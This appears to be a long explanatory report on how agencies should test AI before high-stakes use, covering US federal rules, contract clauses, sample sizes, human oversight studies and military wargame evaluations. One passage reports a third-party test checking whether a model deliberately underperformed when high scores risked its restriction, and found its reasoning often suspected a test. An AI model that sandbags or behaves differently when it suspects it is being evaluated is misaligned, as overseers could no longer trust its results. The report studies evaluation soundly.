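Production monitoring can detect a change in the people who apply, which a fixed test can't. A separate 2026 NIST report, AI 800-4, covers the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment. Among other things, it distinguishes checking that a system still works as intended from checking that its infrastructure provides a consistent service. For the benefits office, the first kind of check covers wrong labels and the second covers failed requests.

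Suppose the assistant sorts 2,000 applications a week and usually labels 30% of them "not eligible". Chance alone would normally move that share by no more than about 2 points. If it rises to 36%, the model may have become stricter, or a large employer may have raised wages and pushed many applicants over the income limit.

Running the regression test helps separate these explanations. If the assistant now labels some old applications "not eligible" when it used to pass them, something in the system has changed. If it labels the old applications the same way as before, the applicants have probably changed, although the assistant could be failing on a new kind of document that the test doesn't include.

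To measure accuracy on live claims, the office needs correct labels for some of them. Each week it could draw 50 at random and have a caseworker decide them without seeing the assistant's label. After 13 weeks it would have 650, enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 2.3 points. A caseworker should also look at complaints and successful appeals as they come in, because a weekly sample of 50 may miss a rare fault. The 650 would then supply the new cases for the next retest, including any with payslip layouts or kinds of work that didn't exist when the office chose its original 400.

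## What governments require before high-stakes use

The benefits office has so far tested its assistant because testing is good practice, but a US federal office would also be required to test. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the main rules for AI that federal agencies build, buy or have others run for them. The memo doesn't directly cover state offices, which handle many American benefits, including food assistance.

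### Which uses count as high-impact

OMB requires tests only for **high-impact AI**. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
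- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, parole decisions, risk assessments of asylum seekers, federal hiring and firing, and decisions on who gets a federal benefit. The assistant falls under the federal benefit category. An official can set aside the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the assistant doesn't meet the definition.

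Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision, a term OMB doesn't define. An assistant's label is hardly a principal basis if a caseworker decides every claim from the documents and looks at the label only afterwards, but it clearly is if the caseworker spends ten seconds on each claim and clicks "accept". Most offices will probably be somewhere in between. Human oversight isn't enough to exempt a use, because OMB's definition applies whether or not a person oversees it.

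### The seven minimum practices

An OMB memo gave agencies one year, until April 3, 2026, to document seven practices for every high-impact use of AI. Agencies must safely stop any use that doesn't comply.

| Practice | What the agency must do | How OMB qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the AI and plan for its risks in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes | Agencies without access to the model may test it from outside |
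| Impact assessment | Record the AI's purpose, benefits, data, costs and likely effects on rights, then obtain an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Updates "as appropriate" |
| Monitoring | Keep testing, with periodic human review, to find harm and changes | "Where feasible" |
| Staff training | Train and assess the people who act on the output | The agency decides how often |
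| Human oversight | Provide oversight and accountability that suit the use, and a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use their comments in decisions | "Where appropriate" |

The pre-deployment testing requirement gives two options to agencies that can't see a system's code, model or data, which includes almost any agency that rents a commercial model. They can send the service queries and study its outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The benefits office should query the service itself, because a vendor that had the office's 400 applications might tune the assistant on them. OMB recognises this risk elsewhere in the memo and advises agencies to check that vendors aren't relying directly on the test data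 to train their systems.

The impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process. If the assistant scores 90%, the office therefore also has to know how often its caseworkers are right without it. If they are right 94% of the time, the office needs a good reason, such as much faster payment, to accept a system that makes more mistakes.

The independent reviewer works for the same agency but must have had no part in developing the system. The reviewer reads the impact assessment and points out concerns or gaps, and the agency must pass these comments to the official who accepts the risk. OMB doesn't require the reviewer to rerun the test or read any transcripts, and gives the reviewer no veto. If the reviewer objects that the test included only 20 self-employed applicants, the official can still sign, but the file will then contain both the objection and the signature.

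Agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or the way people use it. They must also plan to reassess the AI after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This definition is a little circular, because an agency can't know whether a new model snapshot has made the old score misleading until it has tested the snapshot. The safest reading is that every change of model calls for a retest.

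### What OMB leaves open

OMB sets no minimum number of test cases or runs, no margin of error and no pass mark. The office could test the assistant on 20 old applications and, if it got 19 right, report an accuracy of 95%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 76%, but the office would apparently still have met the requirement for pre-deployment testing.

OMB does not explicitly require agencies to measure error rates separately for different groups. Where relevant, agencies must describe what their data contain about legally protected classes, and the impact assessment must cover any planned steps against harms such as unlawful discrimination. An agency could meet both requirements without counting how many disabled applicants its assistant wrongly refuses.

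There is a reasonable case for leaving the numbers out, because the memo covers traffic control, translation and parole, and an error rate that is tolerable in one could be disastrous in another. OMB calls the practices an initial baseline and wants agencies to match their precautions to the risk. It could still have told each agency to choose its own pass mark before testing and explain the choice, which would have suited every kind of use.

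### Waivers and pilots

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, but can't delegate that decision. The officer must first find, in a written risk assessment, that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid.

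The chief AI officer can grant a waiver without the agreement of anyone outside the agency, and OMB may hear of it only afterward. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and the two roles can conflict. The second ground for a waiver is also fairly broad. An office with a six-month backlog might argue that it can't wait for a proper test, even though running 400 old applications through an assistant takes far less than six months.

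Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still follow the seven practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. OMB doesn't give a numerical limit for scale or duration. At 2,000 applications a week, a six-month pilot would cover 52,000 applications, and a wrongful refusal during a pilot harms the applicant as much as one afterwards.

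### How much outsiders can check

Agencies must publish a plan for complying with the memo and, with some exceptions, an annual inventory of their AI uses. They must also publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The memo doesn't require them to publish test results or impact assessments. Outsiders can therefore find out how an agency classified a tool more easily than how well it tested the tool.

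The inventories have already drawn criticism. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that agencies have often treated a tool as outside the high-impact category if it doesn't directly make a decision. This is evidence about how agencies classify tools, but it doesn't show how many of the tools they classified as high-impact had gone through all seven practices by the April deadline.

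### The dispute over tools that advise a person

OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has since adopted much the same reasoning. In August 2026 it advised departments that four uses of AI in hiring generally aren't high-impact: writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer and analysing hiring statistics. OPM argued that avoiding AI may be making federal hiring slower and worse, and its chief information officer, Adam Starr, blamed "overly cautious" agencies that treated any AI in hiring as high-impact.

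OPM argued that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official has given the decision its own justification, so the AI's output is generally no longer a principal basis for it. OPM did not argue that human oversight alone is enough to exempt a tool.

Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to this part. He argued that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job, yet the agency can still skip the safeguards. He added that labelling a tool high-impact doesn't ban its use. OPM made the same point in its memo, which weakens the case for avoiding the label.

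M-25-21 offers some support for both sides. OMB accepts that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without meeting the definition of high-impact, as OPM argues. But OMB also counts AI that "merely informs" a decision as a source of risk. And the definition refers to "a" principal basis, so the official's review and the AI's output might both qualify.

OPM's reasoning is sound when the independent review happens, but often it won't. If an agency's AI ranks 500 applicants and a manager carefully reads the top 20 files, the manager has independently reviewed those 20 people but passed over the other 480 based only on the ranking. The benefits office would have the same problem if caseworkers checked only the claims that the assistant labels "eligible".

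### Whether agencies can afford human review

Independent review also takes time. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to decide an application from the documents, 2,000 applications a week take 667 hours, or about 17 full-time caseworkers. Spending two minutes checking each of the assistant's labels instead would take fewer than two caseworkers, but most of that saving comes from giving up the independent review on which OPM's argument depends.

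Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in a talk that after cuts the department no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop, so AI agents would have to do the work and report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would allow this only with minimal privileges for the agents, a good risk management framework and a careful analysis of the networks. He also described continuous monitoring as part of the approach.

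At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping people in the loop. Phogat considers AI a real security threat currently, and argued that whoever gives power to an AI system remains responsible for the consequences.

Rojas was talking about IT and network security, not proposing a way to decide benefit claims, and his safeguards wouldn't transfer well to that use. Restricted privileges and network monitoring can stop an agent from reaching a system it shouldn't touch, but a wrongful refusal is an ordinary entry in a system the assistant has permission to use.

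If the staff shortage is as widespread as Rojas suggests, it also undermines OPM's reasoning. An agency can't avoid the high-impact category by relying on thorough human review if it has nobody to do the review. A benefits office that wants the two-minute check should accept that its assistant is high-impact and follow the seven practices.

### What a contract lets the government test

The office also needs the vendor's cooperation. In M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy, including in real-world conditions, and to consider contract terms on monitoring and evaluation. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing more fully.

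The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has gone into more detail. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the March and June 2026 drafts of a standard contract clause. GSA released the final version at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19 as a deviation from GSA's usual purchasing rules. Formal rulemaking is still to come.

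According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause covers chatbots, agents and similar products if a language model is a material feature and the product handles government data. It would cover the benefits assistant. The clause mainly protects government data, but it also gives the government several rights that matter for testing. The terms in the table come from two accounts of the final text: *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers.

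| What the government can do | Terms | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run its own automated tests | On the system as the contractor has configured it for government users | The contractor need only make its best efforts to provide testing tools |
| Hear about harmful changes | Notice within seven calendar days | The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change |
| Try a new model alongside the old one | At least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | The contractor need only make reasonable efforts |
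| See how the system reached a result | A summary of recorded steps, sources and choices of model | Only for functions that the system performs and records |

The government can also suspend its use of the model at any time.

The right to test the system as deployed is the most valuable of these for the benefits office, because a vendor might demonstrate a separate copy with a different set-up. The office still needs its own applications, labels and graders. As Zava points out, a buyer without a test suite can do little with an evaluation window.

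The notice of harmful changes may come late or not at all. It applies to a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards, or makes the model less accurate or truthful. A contractor who believes an update improves the model has nothing harmful to report, even if the update helps most customers but makes the assistant worse at reading payslips. Faults can also go undiagnosed for weeks, as Anthropic's routing error did in 2025, and the seven days wouldn't start until the contractor had identified the problem.

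Different terms apply when another company controls the model. If that company retires it, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make its best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire the model on November 30, so an office that heard a week later would have had 54 days to test a replacement. But Google has recently given as little as two weeks' notice for some stable models, which after the same delay would leave the office only a week to run the comparison, read the disagreements and get approval.

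Repeat testing also becomes harder when the contract ends, because the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and custom work, including fine-tuned model weights and search indexes, unless the government gives other instructions in writing. Deletion protects applicants' privacy, but it also destroys the version of the assistant the office would want to compare with the next one. The office should run its final comparisons and collect its transcripts before the contract closes.

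### Testing for "ideological content"

The clause lets the government assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Earlier drafts also required contractors to follow "unbiased AI principles", which come from a presidential order on the AI that agencies may buy. Will (2026) collected reactions to the final version in *‘Hallelujah’*. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, was pleased that GSA had removed most of this language, which she considered technically and contractually unworkable.

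Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry worries that officials could call a view ideological and refuse to work with a company because of it. Anex-Ries thinks the final wording leaves less room for political pressure than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

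McSherry's objection is also a good technical one, because two testers who define "ideological" differently could reach opposite results for the same model. If the benefits assistant told a refused applicant that the law sets a lower income limit for recent immigrants, one official could see a correct statement of the rule and another a political comment.

### The EU and the UK

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is stricter than M-25-21 about test results. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. The provider of such a system must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and state its accuracy in the instructions. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

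The Act therefore requires a pass mark, but the provider chooses the number, which must suit the system's purpose. If the benefits office had built the assistant itself and set a pass mark of 95%, it couldn't lower the mark to 90% after the assistant scored 90%.

The EU faces an argument similar to the one over "principal basis", because the Act exempts some AI that doesn't materially influence a decision, such as a tool that only does preparatory work. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. The benefits assistant probably wouldn't qualify for it, even if a caseworker reviewed every label.

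The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. An office in the EU should check which date applies to it before planning its tests.

The UK relies more on guidance. Its *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells government departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. A separate transparency standard calls on them to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. These records help outsiders ask questions about a tool, but they don't set a minimum accuracy for it.

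### Military and intelligence use

The rules that protect benefit applicants mostly don't apply to national security. M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the seven practices for their other systems either, though OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department has to follow the practices for its other AI, such as a tool for screening civilian job applicants, but it doesn't have to inventory its individual AI uses.

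For excluded systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the intelligence community's ethical principles for AI and the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of that directive requires realistic testing and says weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Like OMB, the department leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to be decided case by case. The EU AI Act also excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

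The current US administration wants national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 directive calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and orders agencies to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

### Tests of a model before its release

Governments also test models themselves, separately from any agency's decision to use one. In the US, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this testing, under voluntary agreements with companies. The White House also deals with the companies. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, and noted that many details of the process were confidential.

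Tests before release usually check whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network. A model could pass all of them and still misread a third of the payslips it receives.

The two kinds of testing are converging in federal purchasing. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies, and in March 2026 it made an agreement with CAISI. Shared tests might save dozens of agencies from repeating the same basic checks, but under M-25-21 the benefits office would still have to test its own assistant.

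## What extra evidence high-stakes use needs

Government rules mostly leave each agency to decide how much testing is enough. The benefits office could pick the worst mistake its assistant might make, decide how often it could tolerate that mistake, and work out what test would show that it is rare enough.

### From harm to the number of test cases

Suppose the most serious mistake is to label an eligible person with no other income "not eligible". That person may be unable to pay the rent, and winning an appeal months later won't undo an eviction. The office handles about 104,000 applications a year. If its managers accept at most ten of these mistakes a year, the assistant can make no more than one in about 10,000 applications.

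The figure of ten is a moral judgement, and people who live on the benefit might choose a lower one. A limit on the total also lets small offices take bigger risks with each person. An office with 1,000 applications a year could make the mistake in one of every 100 and still stay within the limit. The benefits office should also limit the risk to each applicant and check that the mistakes don't all fall on one group.

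The next step is to turn the tolerable rate into a number of test cases. If the assistant makes the mistake in a share p of applications, its chance of making none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. A test without a single mistake rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Test cases without a serious mistake | Highest rate not ruled out | Cases in a million | Mistakes a year at this office |
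|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 | 780 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 104 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10 |

Even with a perfect result on its 400 applications, the office couldn't rule out 780 serious mistakes a year. Testing 30,000 applications would cost $900,000 at $30 per correct label.

An assistant that only just meets the limit, with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, would also have a 95% chance of failing this test by making at least one serious mistake in 30,000 cases. After one mistake, the office would need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim. To have an 80% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a serious mistake, the assistant would need a true rate of about 1 in 134,000.

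The calculation assumes that the office drew the cases at random from the applications the assistant will handle, and that the grader spots every serious mistake. If the grader misses 40% of them, finding none in 30,000 cases rules out only serious-mistake rates above about 1 in 6,000.

### Why repeated trials are not new cases

To lower the limit from 0.75% to 0.15%, the office would need to test 2,000 different applications. Running the same 400 five times might cost less, but it could miss the same faults each time. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses anyone who has two employers and receives cash from both, and that one applicant in 1,000 fits this description. There is a 67% chance that the 400 applications include no such person, in which case the office could run them a hundred times without finding the fault. With 2,000 different applications, it would have an 86% chance of including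 at least one.

Repeated trials count as extra evidence if a fault can affect any application at random, as when a server occasionally corrupts an answer. But the office doesn't know in advance which kind of fault the system has, so it should claim only what 400 cases can support.

Researchers who collect very large numbers of answers face the same problem. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected 380,560 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. The questions were variations on 151 scenarios, so they treated the scenario as the unit of analysis.

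### When 30,000 cases are out of reach

The office can test fewer cases by concentrating on the applications where a serious mistake is most likely. If it were sure that these mistakes affect only self-employed people, who make up 5% of applicants, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1 in 500 among the self-employed. The office could rule out that rate with about 1,500 of their applications. But those cases can't test the assumption that no one else is affected, because they provide no evidence about other applicants. Caseworkers can also invent difficult applications, which are good for finding faults but can't show how often the faults occur in real life.

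A staged rollout produces more cases. In the first stage, caseworkers would decide every claim as usual without seeing the assistant's label. At 2,000 applications a week, the office would have 30,000 comparisons in 15 weeks and would pay for extra expert labels only where the caseworker and the assistant disagreed. But this stage would save no staff time, and it would miss any mistake that both make. Later stages could let the assistant affect a few hundred claims a week, then more. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a gradual introduction like this because even a carefully designed trial can't anticipate everything that happens in real use.

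The office could also limit what the assistant does. If the software lets it enter only "eligible" or "needs a caseworker", it can't refuse anyone, and the office can verify this by reading a few lines of code. If 30% of applications would otherwise have received "not eligible", caseworkers would have to decide another 600 a week, which at 20 minutes each is work for about five full-time staff. The office would also have to monitor waiting times, because an eligible person who waits four months for a caseworker can lose their home, as can someone the assistant refused.

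### Which mistakes, and who suffers them

Suppose the office compares two assistants on the 400 applications. The first makes 40 errors, needlessly sending 36 simple claims to a caseworker and wrongly refusing four people. The second makes 30 errors, 15 of each kind. The second scores higher, 92.5% against 90%, even though it wrongly refuses 11 more people.

Weighting errors by severity guards against choosing the second assistant only because it makes fewer of them. If a needless referral counts as 1 and a wrongful refusal as w, the first assistant's total is 36 + 4w and the second's is 15 + 15w. The first is better whenever a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a needless referral. Managers who can't agree on an exact weight could probably still agree that it is above 1.9.

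Experts have to spend time rating errors and debating weights. A weighted total can also hide a disaster among hundreds of small successes, so the office should list each serious mistake separately. Princeton University similarly told NIST in a comment that frequent harmless failures can be easier to accept than a rare disaster. Aircraft systems already have to meet different reliability targets depending on the consequences of a failure.

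Reporting results separately for each affected group can reveal unequal treatment that an average hides. If disabled applicants make up 5% of the total, an overall wrongful refusal rate of 5% could mean 24% for them and 4% for everyone else. Separate results require many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 5% in one group and 10% in another, the office would need about 430 eligible applicants from each. It would also have to hold sensitive information, such as who is disabled.

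Finding no significant difference in a small sample doesn't show that the groups fare equally. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who did not contest a claim, used a stricter method, equivalence testing, and found that all differences in accuracy between demographic groups were smaller than two percentage points. The study paired the results within each of 155 cases, which makes the comparison precise but holds the paperwork constant, so it can't detect disparities caused by differences in paperwork. For example, a benefits assistant might treat two names identically and still do worse for immigrants because more of their payslips are in another language.

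### Secret cases, fixed plans and outside testers

A system can score high because its developers tuned or trained it on the test. Keeping the test cases secret guards against this. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. But secrecy also prevents applicants' lawyers and researchers from checking the cases for wrong labels. The office could publish its method and a sample of retired cases, with personal details removed, and add new cases each year.

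A plan fixed in advance guards against repeating a test until it gives the desired result. Suppose the office requires a score of 85%, and the assistant's true accuracy is 84%. The assistant has about a 32% chance of passing on any 400 new applications, and about an 85% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh sets. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, evaluators describe success in terms of both the metrics and the uncertainty of the estimates. The office's plan might require the whole 95% interval to lie above 85% and specify how many attempts the vendor gets. If someone finds a broken test case halfway through, the office should allow corrections but report the results with and without them.

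Outside testing helps keep the hopes of the people who built or bought the system from biasing its evaluation. The federal rules require only a reviewer from the same agency. An outside tester would draw its own sample of applications and grade them itself.

Testing a model well often requires more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI describes a test in which the research group Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a scenario where high scores might block its release or lead the company to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, which suggests it wasn't deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the comparison samples. Testers who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to be cautious about the result.

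Outside testers depend on the company's goodwill for access, so those who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Outside testing also costs money and requires someone to share confidential applications. A public auditor with a legal right to the files would be better placed to do this testing than a firm the vendor chooses and pays.

### Written arguments that a system is safe enough

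A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It guards against a gap between what the tests measured and what the office claims. The benefits office's argument might rest on four claims:

1. The assistant makes the serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications.
2. Caseworkers catch at least 90% of those mistakes before they take effect.
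3. Live applications resemble the ones in the test.
4. The office would notice if any of this changed.

If the first two claims both hold, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and 3,000 test cases without a mistake are enough to support the first claim. By relying on its caseworkers, the office has avoided running another 27,000 test cases. But if the caseworkers catch only half of the mistakes, as many as 52 people a year would suffer a mistake, rather than ten.

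*AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) argues that wargames that use language models should not inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit, because ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety in these settings.

Writing a good safety case takes weeks of expert time. The writers usually want approval, so they may produce a persuasive document for a decision that managers have already made. Paying someone else to look for flaws in the argument reduces this risk. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, recommends recording who justifies the assessment, who can scrutinise it and what would trigger action.

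### Testing the caseworker and the assistant together

Tests of the assistant alone provide no evidence for the claim that caseworkers catch 90% of its mistakes. Recent experiments suggest that people both accept wrong advice and ignore good advice.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Those who worked unaided averaged 49%. The others saw suggestions that supposedly came from a chatbot, which the researchers had written so that between 53% and 100% were correct:

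| Suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| None shown | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The caseworkers often failed to use correct advice. On the hardest questions, even caseworkers who received only correct suggestions scored just 65%. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, so a benefits office may not be able to rely on its staff to catch obvious mistakes. However, the caseworkers were answering exam questions, and in their jobs they help people apply rather than decide claims. More than a third also failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because busy staff get distracted at work too.

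Experts are less likely than novices to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but they still do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product would probably be wrong less often, and it isn't obvious whether rarer mistakes are easier or harder to catch.

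Screen design may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort. If accepting a label takes one click and changing it requires a written reason, the office should expect more mistakes to get through.

A trial also needs a proper comparison group. Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The staff rated it highly, and the questions were much better than those in old case files. But staff who worked without the tool in the same trial did just as well, just as quickly. Perhaps people take more care when they know researchers are watching. An office relying only on a staff survey or a comparison with past records would have concluded that the tool worked.

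If the benefits office compares caseworkers with and without the assistant, it should assign applications to them at random. Families often apply more than once, so it should keep each household in the same group, as in *Better Together?* (2025), a trial of risk scores in child protection. It should also run the trial for months. In a 14-week pilot described in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, caseworkers tended to use a chatbot less as time went on. Some of the trial designs in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) have each person work both with and without AI. These designs need fewer people, but a caseworker who has spent a month with the assistant may no longer decide claims as they did before.

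Measuring how many mistakes caseworkers catch is harder than measuring overall accuracy, because a good assistant makes few mistakes. To estimate a catch rate of 90% to within five points, the office needs about 140 mistakes. If serious mistakes occur once in 1,000 applications, caseworkers would have to review about 140,000 applications to see that many. The office would therefore have to plant wrong labels in old applications. It should plant them sparingly, because caseworkers who find a mistake in every third file will probably check more carefully than usual.

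Even excellent reviewers can catch mistakes only in the outputs they see. In *Beyond accuracy*, a small experiment with one model and one task suggested that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to people. If the office's caseworkers review only the assistant's low-confidence labels, they will miss any high-confidence mistakes.

### NIST's ARIA pilot and the TEVV-Athlon draft

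NIST has been developing tests that include people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications in three ways: with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them break their rules (red teaming), and with people who used them normally (field testing).

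The tasks were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot endings, which stood in for leaking private information. They also tried to get unsuitable recipes from a meal planner and invented landmarks from a travel planner. Expert annotators rated the conversations and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. NIST gives three examples:

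| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Normal use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because they did different tasks. But the kind of test made a large difference to each application's results. The travel planner looked almost free of risk until people used it. The meal planner looked worst on the fixed prompts. In these examples the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores, so a good result in one kind of test can't cancel a bad result in another.

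The scores are rough. The fixed tests used only three to eight prompts per task, and NIST is still working on how to measure the uncertainty. Annotators also struggled to judge some conversations, initially answering "unable to determine" 111 times, "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times when asked whether an application had broken its rules. The benefits office could copy the three kinds of test, but it couldn't treat an ARIA score as permission to deploy a system, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme isn't designed for operational, oversight or certification testing. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

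The TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 covers the planning of a whole assessment. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages, which the office could follow like this:

- **Articulate and organize:** state that the aim is to pay eligible people sooner without refusing more of them wrongly.
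- **Define and construct:** choose what to measure, such as wrongful refusals and waiting times, and build the tests.
- **Apply and measure:** run them on the assistant, and on caseworkers with and without it.
- **Synthesize and interrogate:** decide what the results support and what they leave uncertain.

NIST sets no standard list of tests that every system must pass. It also warns about Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it. Marks, a risk consultant, fears that organisations will turn the framework into another checklist and suggests asking what the evaluation didn't test. Without a standard list, an office keen to launch its assistant can follow all four stages and still choose easy tests, a risk that Marks plays down.

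### Simulated military and diplomatic crises

Researchers use simulations to evaluate how language models handle nuclear crises because the possible harm is enormous, there are almost no past cases to test on, and experts disagree about the right answer.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models play several countries in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

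Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise a US president in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers in each simulation and compared every pair. Their measure, based on BERTScore, gives 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To interpret the scores, they first measured the effect of altering ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08 on average, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning, and each of the five models gave answers that differed from one another by more than that. For most of the models, rewording the question at temperature 0 could change the advice more than random sampling did. The measure can't show whether any of the advice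 was bad, since two different plans can both be sensible.

Jensen and colleagues later used multiple-choice questions, which make disagreements easier to count, and asked each question five times with the options shuffled. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions but recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

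The bound on rare failures also applies here. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, but the test had only 76 escalation scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of possible crises, which they aren't, Claude could still choose nuclear use in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

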